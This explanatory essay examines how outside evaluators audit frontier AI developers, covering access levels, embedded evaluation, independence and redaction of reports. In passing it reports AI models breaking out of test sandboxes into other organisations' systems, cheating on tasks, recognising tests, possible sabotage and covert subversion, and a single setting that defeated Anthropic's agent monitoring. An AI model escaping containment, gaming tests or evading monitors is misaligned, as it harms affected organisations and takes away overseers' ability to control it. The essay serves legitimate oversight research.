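Evaluators also stand to gain from more evaluation. The open letter calls on every frontier AI company to embed several evaluation organisations, and its signatories include the heads of organisations that could get the work, though they signed in a personal capacity. Kalkar and colleagues, who want evaluation extended to the many businesses that use AI, have a similar interest. Some of them work at Humane Intelligence, which carries out AI evaluations, and two run a project that supplies methods for the kind of testing they recommend. This is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Their proposal limits the conflict by letting lawmakers, not evaluators, decide which systems need an evaluation.

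Other critics think the developers gain most. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For instance, a company could invite a respected evaluator, show it a narrow part of its work, and then cite the visit as proof that it needs no regulation. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Anthropic replies that embedded evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for the safety of its models. The AI Evaluator Forum likewise says embedded evaluation should add to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not replace them. The Center for Democracy and Technology is a member of the forum, so some of the evaluators' allies share this worry.

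## How much must an outside evaluator be able to see?

A developer that doesn't pay an evaluator and has no power over its staff can still steer the result by choosing what the evaluator sees. Suppose Northgate, the invented developer of N1, has 10,000 transcripts of N1 working as an agent inside the company, and N1 sabotages its task in 20 of them. An evaluator that reads 500 transcripts chosen at random has a 36% chance of missing all 20. If it reads 2,000, the chance falls to about 1%. But if Northgate chooses the transcripts, the evaluator can't calculate that chance. It might read 2,000 and find nothing because an engineer left out the bad ones, or because the search used to select the transcripts accidentally skipped the kind of task on which N1 misbehaves.

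This evaluator chose its own method and wrote its own conclusion, but Northgate chose the evidence, and the evidence largely determined the conclusion. An evaluator that sees only what the developer selects is therefore not fully independent, even when the developer selects in good faith. It helps if the evaluator can at least find out how the developer selected the evidence. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an incident at OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, reports that the two nonprofits asked how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

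### What each kind of access can show

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | A customer can get the model to write a phishing email | The model is unable to plan a cyberattack |
| Queries without safety filters | The model knows enough to help with a particular attack | The safeguards on the released product would block that help |
| Reasoning traces | The model failed a test because it chose to refuse | The model has no hidden aims |
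| Model internals | A month of retraining did not bring out a dangerous ability | The company would notice if the model misbehaved at work |
| Internal documents and staff | The company has a procedure for alarms, and its staff know it | The alarms go off when they should |

An evaluator using ordinary queries needs only one harmful answer to prove that the model can give it, but failing to get one is much weaker evidence that the model can't. Filters may have hidden what the model can do, or the developer's query limits may have allowed too few attempts. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator that tries 100 times will miss it about 90% of the time.

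Testing a model without its filters gives a better estimate of its abilities, but customers can't buy that version, so the evaluator also needs the one with safeguards to judge the product. Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, help the evaluator tell whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it. They are weaker evidence that a model isn't deceptive, because its reasoning can lay out a deception without calling it one, as Claude Opus 4's tended to do in OpenAI's 2025 tests.

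Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class all three of these as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. For example, the evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. The evaluator can then calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for the model to give it. White-box access is complete, so the evaluator can study the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes a prompt) and retrain it to see whether a hidden ability emerges.

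Access to a model's internals matters more when the model can recognise a test, an ability Apollo Research (2026) calls evaluation awareness. If such a model is also capable of deception, it could behave well for the evaluator and differently after release. More queries won't solve this, since the model may recognise those too. Evidence from inside the model might, but nobody has yet shown that it can reliably rule out deception.

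Even complete access to a model reveals little about the company that uses it. Documents and interviews can show what the company intends to do, but someone has to test its live systems to learn whether they work. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so that Anthropic was much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider with even the best possible access to Claude alone would not have found it.

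### Which version, and for how long?

Outside evaluators have mostly tested a model's final checkpoint, the saved copy that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on these tests, mainly because harm can occur earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing broke out of their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and got into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A test just before release could not have prevented this, because the models were still in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this case, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the incident supports its argument.

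The results of testing an early checkpoint may not apply to the released model, since further training may change it. An update after release may change it too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically if any of those conditions is no longer met. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues also ask developers to keep old versions available, so that other researchers can repeat a test after the developer has moved on to a newer model.

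The same paper describes evaluators getting anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less than the institute says it needs to run and report even automated tests. With more time, an evaluator can fix faulty tests and design new ones for the model being evaluated. This can also help the developer, because a rushed evaluation may overestimate a danger as well as miss one. But a longer evaluation takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

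Access is also of little use without enough people to examine the material. METR and Redwood spent only six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

### Access levels and assurance levels

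In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they believe match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
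| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The information might include the training data, the results of the developer's own tests, and details of its safeguards. More access to a model doesn't always come with more information about it. METR had only black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI gave it more than minimal information, which puts the evaluation somewhere between AL1 and AL2. When METR reviewed Anthropic's unredacted Sabotage Risk Report, it had a lot of confidential information but didn't need special access to the model. A reader would learn more from separate grades for access and information than from a single level.

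The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues grade audits of the whole company instead.

- **AAL-1** was the peak of practice in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can mainly speak about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
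- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** involve still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company that would materially affect the findings. Neither level is feasible yet, technically or organisationally.

Greater access does not guarantee greater assurance. Northgate could give an evaluator full white-box access to N1 while its own engineers work with N2, a more dangerous model unknown to the evaluator. The evaluation would reach AL3 for N1 but offer no assurance about Northgate. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation after examining only one component. To avoid this, they want auditors to interview staff and see records of how the company makes decisions and allocates its computing power. A large, unexplained block of computing time in those records might be the only outward sign of N2.

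### Evaluators move inside the companies

METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March were the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, according to Charnock and colleagues. The idea spread quickly after the Hugging Face incident. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

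On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which more than 100 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five minimum conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. AI companies must not own or govern them, and no payment may depend on the findings.
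2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and encourages them to say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can redact their reports only briefly and for narrow reasons.
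4. **Protection from retaliation.** The company can't punish an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, for example by suing it, and the evaluator has reason to believe its funding will continue.
5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. They can also talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one. The exceptions protect the data of customers and other outsiders.

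The last condition matches the evaluator's access to that of an employee with a similar job, without requiring the company to open every file. This gives both sides a standard to cite in a dispute. If Northgate's own risk team can search all 10,000 transcripts of N1, the evaluator should be able to search them too. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues recommend the same comparison. They add that the developer should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason not to, and should tell the evaluator that reason.

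Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion. In the announcement, Anthropic described embedded evaluators as people who can watch a model develop during training and follow the company's decisions about how to build and deploy it. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards existed for what these evaluators should see.

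By 15 October, Anthropic had begun to give METR such access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can redact confidential details. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

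Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on far more internal evidence than a test through an API could provide. Yet researchers at both METR and Anthropic were still very unsure how to interpret the evidence, because much of it had several plausible readings. An evaluator may therefore see the same evidence as the company and still share its uncertainty.

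### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI was more cautious. In September it published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it named its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

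| Assessor | Subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
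| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with raw reasoning traces, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Finding and correcting problems during training | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |

Apollo has the most clearly structured assignment. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its subject is subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the controls on them. The team will assess four claims:

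1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Starting from claims makes gaps in the evidence easier to see. If OpenAI withholds some of the training data, a reader knows that the first claim is in doubt. The claims also depend on each other. The third is weak if the fourth fails, because a clean record of internal use means little if a model can hide its reasoning. But the team may not look for dangers outside the four claims, which an evaluator free to look around the company might notice.

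METR's assignment handles the selection problem reasonably. OpenAI chose the training run, but it chose its largest one, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's assignment is harder to call an evaluation because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

The terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit and one of the assessors, acknowledges this in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, saying that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Both organizations intend to follow up with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

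Critics object most to the limits on assessors talking to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem in confidence therefore can't safely do so through Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

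These terms do not meet the open letter's fifth condition, which calls for candid one-to-one conversations and access like a senior employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the partners are credible. But he notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and doesn't mention Altman's promise. Under the accord, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which is a much easier promise to keep than Altman's because companies can meet it without letting an auditor into the building.

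Other leading companies have committed to less than Anthropic and OpenAI, which have named evaluators and published some of the terms. The open letter links to supportive posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but Charnock and colleagues say Musk and Nadella have signalled only "general support".

### Does working inside a company cost independence?

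An embedded evaluator works at the company's desks and on its computers, and the company often vets the evaluator's team. Each member of Transluce's team, for instance, needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Evaluators who see the company's staff every day may also come to like them and share their view of which risks are serious.

Working inside a company doesn't by itself destroy an evaluator's independence. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work inside the banks they inspect, in a lockable room with read-only access to relevant systems. But the law gives them the right to be there, while an AI evaluator needs the company's permission, which the company can decline to renew. Working on-site therefore increases the evaluator's dependence on future access, already the hardest tie to remove, because a team that has spent months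 learning one company's systems has more to lose than a team that tests models through an API.

The Center for Democracy and Technology objects instead that an honest assessment can still examine the wrong thing. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. OpenAI's first phase has a similar limit, since it focuses on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Someone worried about what ChatGPT tells a depressed teenager will learn little from it, however good the evaluators' access is.

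Access also does not guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure them now that companies have promised evaluators access. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Embedded work is especially hard to repeat. Only another invited evaluator could repeat METR's work inside Anthropic, whereas anyone can download StarCoder for free and rerun a test on it.

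Transluce will publish a record of what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is probably the most useful protection, because readers can judge how the evidence was selected even if they can't see it. It also gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee will also get the unredacted findings.

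Embedding several organisations, as the open letter demands, makes it harder for a company to win over all of them. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining the company would also reduce their temptation to please it. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners may not accept paid work for a year from a bank they have examined. A similar rule would have covered the member of METR's Anthropic team who was discussing a job with Anthropic. OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods" as well as conflict disclosures.

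Other protections conflict with one another. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers log what embedded evaluators do and check it against the agreed scope. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also show the developer which suspicions the evaluator was pursuing, perhaps early enough to prepare an answer. They mention unannounced assessments as an option, which would make preparation harder. They also discuss an exit clause, which could let a developer withdraw before the findings appeared. The developer could then invite close scrutiny at little risk to its reputation.

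An evaluator gives up some independence by working inside a company, but if it stays outside, it depends on whatever the company chooses to send. METR's discovery of the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring is the best evidence that working inside can be worth that loss. It would not be worth it if a company used embedded evaluators as a reason to restrict everyone else's access, because researchers who don't need the company's permission are best placed to point out what the embedded evaluators missed.

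### The security cost of access

Every kind of access that helps an evaluator could also help a thief or a spy. A model without safeguards can help with a real cyberattack as readily as with a simulated one. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. According to research cited by Charnock and colleagues, attackers who compromised an evaluator's access might be able to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), remove its safety controls or insert a backdoor. Internal documents can show a competitor how the company trains its models or show a criminal where its defences are weak.

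Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key to models that were already public, and they later probed METR systematically. Stealing such a key does limited damage, but a key to an unreleased model with no safeguards would be far more valuable. More evaluators will hold keys of that kind as they are given more access.

The tests themselves can cause harm. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which internal models taking cybersecurity tests in misconfigured environments reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August 2026, news reports described a similar incident with a Meta model. If companies with large security teams can make such mistakes, a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could make them too when it runs dangerous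 tests on its own computers. Evaluators with wider access therefore need strong containment for their tests as well as good protection against break-ins.

But the same incidents also support letting evaluators in. Outsiders had not meaningfully examined the monitoring and containment that failed, and some of Anthropic's incidents initially went undetected. The security case against access is strongest when it means sending sensitive models and documents to many outside organisations, and much weaker when it means letting a few vetted people examine them on the company's premises. There, the company can supply the computers, escort visitors and check what they take away. The drawback is that people on site overhear conversations and see systems unrelated to their assignment.

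Technical tools may eventually reduce the need for such compromises. Structured access lets an evaluator run certain tests on a model's internals through an API without holding the weights. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer, could let someone analyse data without seeing all of it, though Charnock and colleagues caution in their January paper that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. The evaluator would then need to trust that system, and if it were the developer's own model, the developer would again be choosing what the evaluator sees.

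Developers also face the legal risk that a court could order them to hand over an evaluator's notes, as one ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As with tests by rivals, a company that refuses to take part avoids creating such evidence. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would give no assurance. They are less worried about trade secrets, because an embedded evaluator bound by a strict enough waiting period might be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join one straight away.

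## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish?

An evaluator can read a developer's transcripts, question its staff and still be unable to tell the public what it learned. That depends on the contract, which the evaluator usually signs before it sees anything. Suppose an evaluator working inside Northgate, the invented developer of N1, finds that the company's monitoring software misses a third of N1's attempts at sabotage. Whether anyone outside Northgate reads about it depends on the following terms:

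- Confidentiality: what the evaluator must keep secret. If this means everything it learns on Northgate's premises, it includes the finding as well as the transcripts behind it.
- Review: the evaluator sends Northgate a draft. On its own, this lets Northgate correct mistakes and argue, but not stop publication.
- Approval: the evaluator can't publish until Northgate agrees. Northgate doesn't have to refuse, because a slow answer may be enough to keep the finding secret until N1 is on sale.
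- Redaction: Northgate can remove passages but can't block the rest. The permitted grounds matter a lot, since a right to remove trade secrets is much narrower than a right to remove anything that isn't already public.
- Time limits: how long Northgate can take over its review, and when the duty of secrecy ends.
- Disclosure of redactions: the evaluator can state that Northgate removed something, and whether the conclusions depended on it. Without this right, readers can't tell a reassuring report from one that has lost its worst findings.

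### OpenAI's terms

Developers normally keep their contracts with outside evaluators confidential, but OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements in November 2025. Under one excerpt, the evaluator may publish its work if the purpose isn't commercial, the text reveals no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI has approved it in writing. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds.

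OpenAI defines confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, everything they produce, and any work the evaluator does with them. A model counts as unreleased if it isn't public by the proposed publication date, so some results stop being confidential once the model launches. But the definition also applies to individual snapshots. A fault found in an early snapshot that OpenAI never released would stay confidential even after the finished model launched. The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so an evaluator needs permission to disclose them.

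Another excerpt, apparently from a separate research agreement, ends the duty of secrecy two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. An evaluator that saw an internal document in August 2026 could discuss it from August 2028, by which time OpenAI would probably have replaced every model the document described. The excerpt also lets researchers publish results from generally available models without approval.

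### How other developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers in November 2025, relying partly on the companies' survey answers. The last column of the table adds later arrangements.

| Developer | Evaluators' right to publish, November 2025 | Arrangements in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After company review and possible redaction | No veto over METR's embedded work, but a right to redact |
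| OpenAI | Freely for tests of released models; with approval for tests before release | Embedded assessors may publish after redaction; no approval right over METR's report on four companies |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | No approval right over METR's report on four companies |
| Meta | No information | No approval right over METR's report on four companies |
| xAI | After company review and possible redaction | |
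| Z.ai | Without approval once the model is released | |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No information | |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, appears to offer the most freedom to publish, but the evaluator it named is subordinate to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which may have more influence than Z.ai over what is published. Google DeepMind's outside evaluators chose their own methods, then gave Google their data and analyses. Google's staff rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports, without naming the evaluators individually.

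Anthropic had no veto over METR, as 春夏冬 (2026) also reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, but it still had influence over the text. METR's next report showed how much a company can remove with only a right to redact.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR discussed the redactions in Anthropic's public version of the Claude Opus 4.6 report and published two versions of its own review, with an appendix explaining how they differed.

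In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, its broad questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. Whatever rights Anthropic had over the text, they didn't prevent METR from publishing this criticism.

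That review also shows a limit of any rule about redactions. Such a rule doesn't cover evidence that a company leaves out of its report from the start, so a report with no redactions can still withhold most of the evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the February report depended heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey, which the public could not examine. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

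### A report on four companies

In early 2026 METR tried an arrangement that gave companies less control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether such models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it.

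METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve this report, and METR had told them so. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

The companies could also leave silently at any point before they approved the release of any confidential information. If six developers joined such an exercise and the two with the worst private reports withdrew, the public report would be accurate about the remaining four but would give readers too favourable a picture of the industry. METR doesn't say whether any company withdrew, and under these terms readers would not expect to find out.

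METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. It contested only the redactions it thought mattered most, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the admissions also show that an evaluator with full legal control of its text may still hold back.

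### What a redaction statement tells a reader

The Frontier Risk Report opens with a redaction statement in which METR wrote that, except where the report notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR therefore saw more than it published, and judged that the missing material would not have changed the reader's view of the conclusions.

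METR made the statement even though, by its own account, the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. It didn't list these cuts because it did not consider them important enough, a decision it called subjective. The statement is therefore only as reliable as METR's judgement, but it is still useful. If a company had removed the main evidence for a reassuring conclusion, METR would have had to say so or publish a false statement under its own name.

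METR stated its rights more explicitly in its later reports on Anthropic, from November 2026. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. The redactions in these reports were much more serious than before.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors might make progress faster than people can check that the new models are safe.

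The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October on estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), a technology executive, notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test the models themselves.

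The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

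Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messier tasks might not have accelerated as much, and that METR's team disagreed about some points.

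METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress had risen from 1 unit a year to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and progress without it would be 1.2 units a year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

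### What Anthropic removed

METR was free to share its most general conclusions about risk, but it wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny.

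The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. The benchmark scores in the public report support an estimate near 2 on their own, though with a wide margin of error. Readers have a much harder time checking METR's finding that no shortage of computing power, data or anything else was holding back further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers can't look for one that METR missed.

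Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence strengthens the case for acceleration. That may be right, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can confirm it. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic also stopped one of METR's checks before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safe. METR reported the decision, so readers at least know that this check was not completed.

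### The August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from Anthropic's data that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

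METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The report's wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was literally consistent with Anthropic's best estimate of 1.97, and it is somewhat defensible because Anthropic thought that estimate was probably too high. But most readers would not guess from this wording that the estimate was almost exactly 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

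The difference in wording between the two versions mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of 15 July, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the difference, and Anthropic let METR publish the criticism even though the company removed much other evidence.

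### A parliamentary committee asks for the full version

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but the removed material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

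In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from the public, but not from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This is a good answer to Anthropic's stated reason, because other developers would learn nothing from a copy that stayed with the committee. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but White's letter did not mention them.

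### What a report needs to contain

Most readers will never see an unredacted copy, so they need enough information in the public report to judge how far to trust it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation report should describe six things:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what later changes would make the findings out of date
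- how they did it
- what access, time, computing power and funding they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report mistakes

The evaluators should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outsiders. They gave each item 0 if the report omitted it, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. They judged only the reporting, so a report could earn full marks by explaining why nobody had reviewed the work.

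The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested, averaging 1.25, but averaged only 0.35 on access. Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access. They averaged 0.15 on how evaluators were chosen and paid, because 17 left it out. The three that gave any information came from developers. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored 0 on this, although outsiders depend most on readers believing they are independent.

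METR's reports have since become more informative. Its November 2026 assessment describes METR's access and staff time, and says that METR was not paid. METR also disclosed that the team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that a report state which claim the test supports and describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, and the methods used to draw out the model's best performance. The system includes the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory, and chances to try again. OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for anything that might distort the result, such as cheating, refusals, or a model's awareness that it was being tested.

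These details can change what a number means. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded successes that came from cheating. In a cyberattack test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. A reader who saw only the result at 10 million tokens could mistake it for the best the model could do.

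The playbook is a good guide to measurement, but OpenAI doesn't ask evaluators to state who paid them or whether the developer approved the text. It also makes its list "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", without asking evaluators to say what they left out for those reasons. A report that followed the playbook and also included the items in *Audit Cards* and a redaction statement like METR's would give outsiders much more information for judging the evaluation.

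### What government institutes publish

A government institute that builds its own tests can describe them without revealing how a developer trains its models. Suppose an institute tests whether N1 can break into a simulated company network, and N1 takes over the network in every run. The institute publishes that result but also discloses that it had switched off N1's safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a mistake in the set-up gave N1 more initial access than intended.

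A reader of this invented report could conclude that N1 is a very capable attacker once it has a foothold, but not that a customer could use the released version to break into a well-defended company from outside. If the institute added that an older model had failed the same test, the reader would also need to know whether that model had the same head start.

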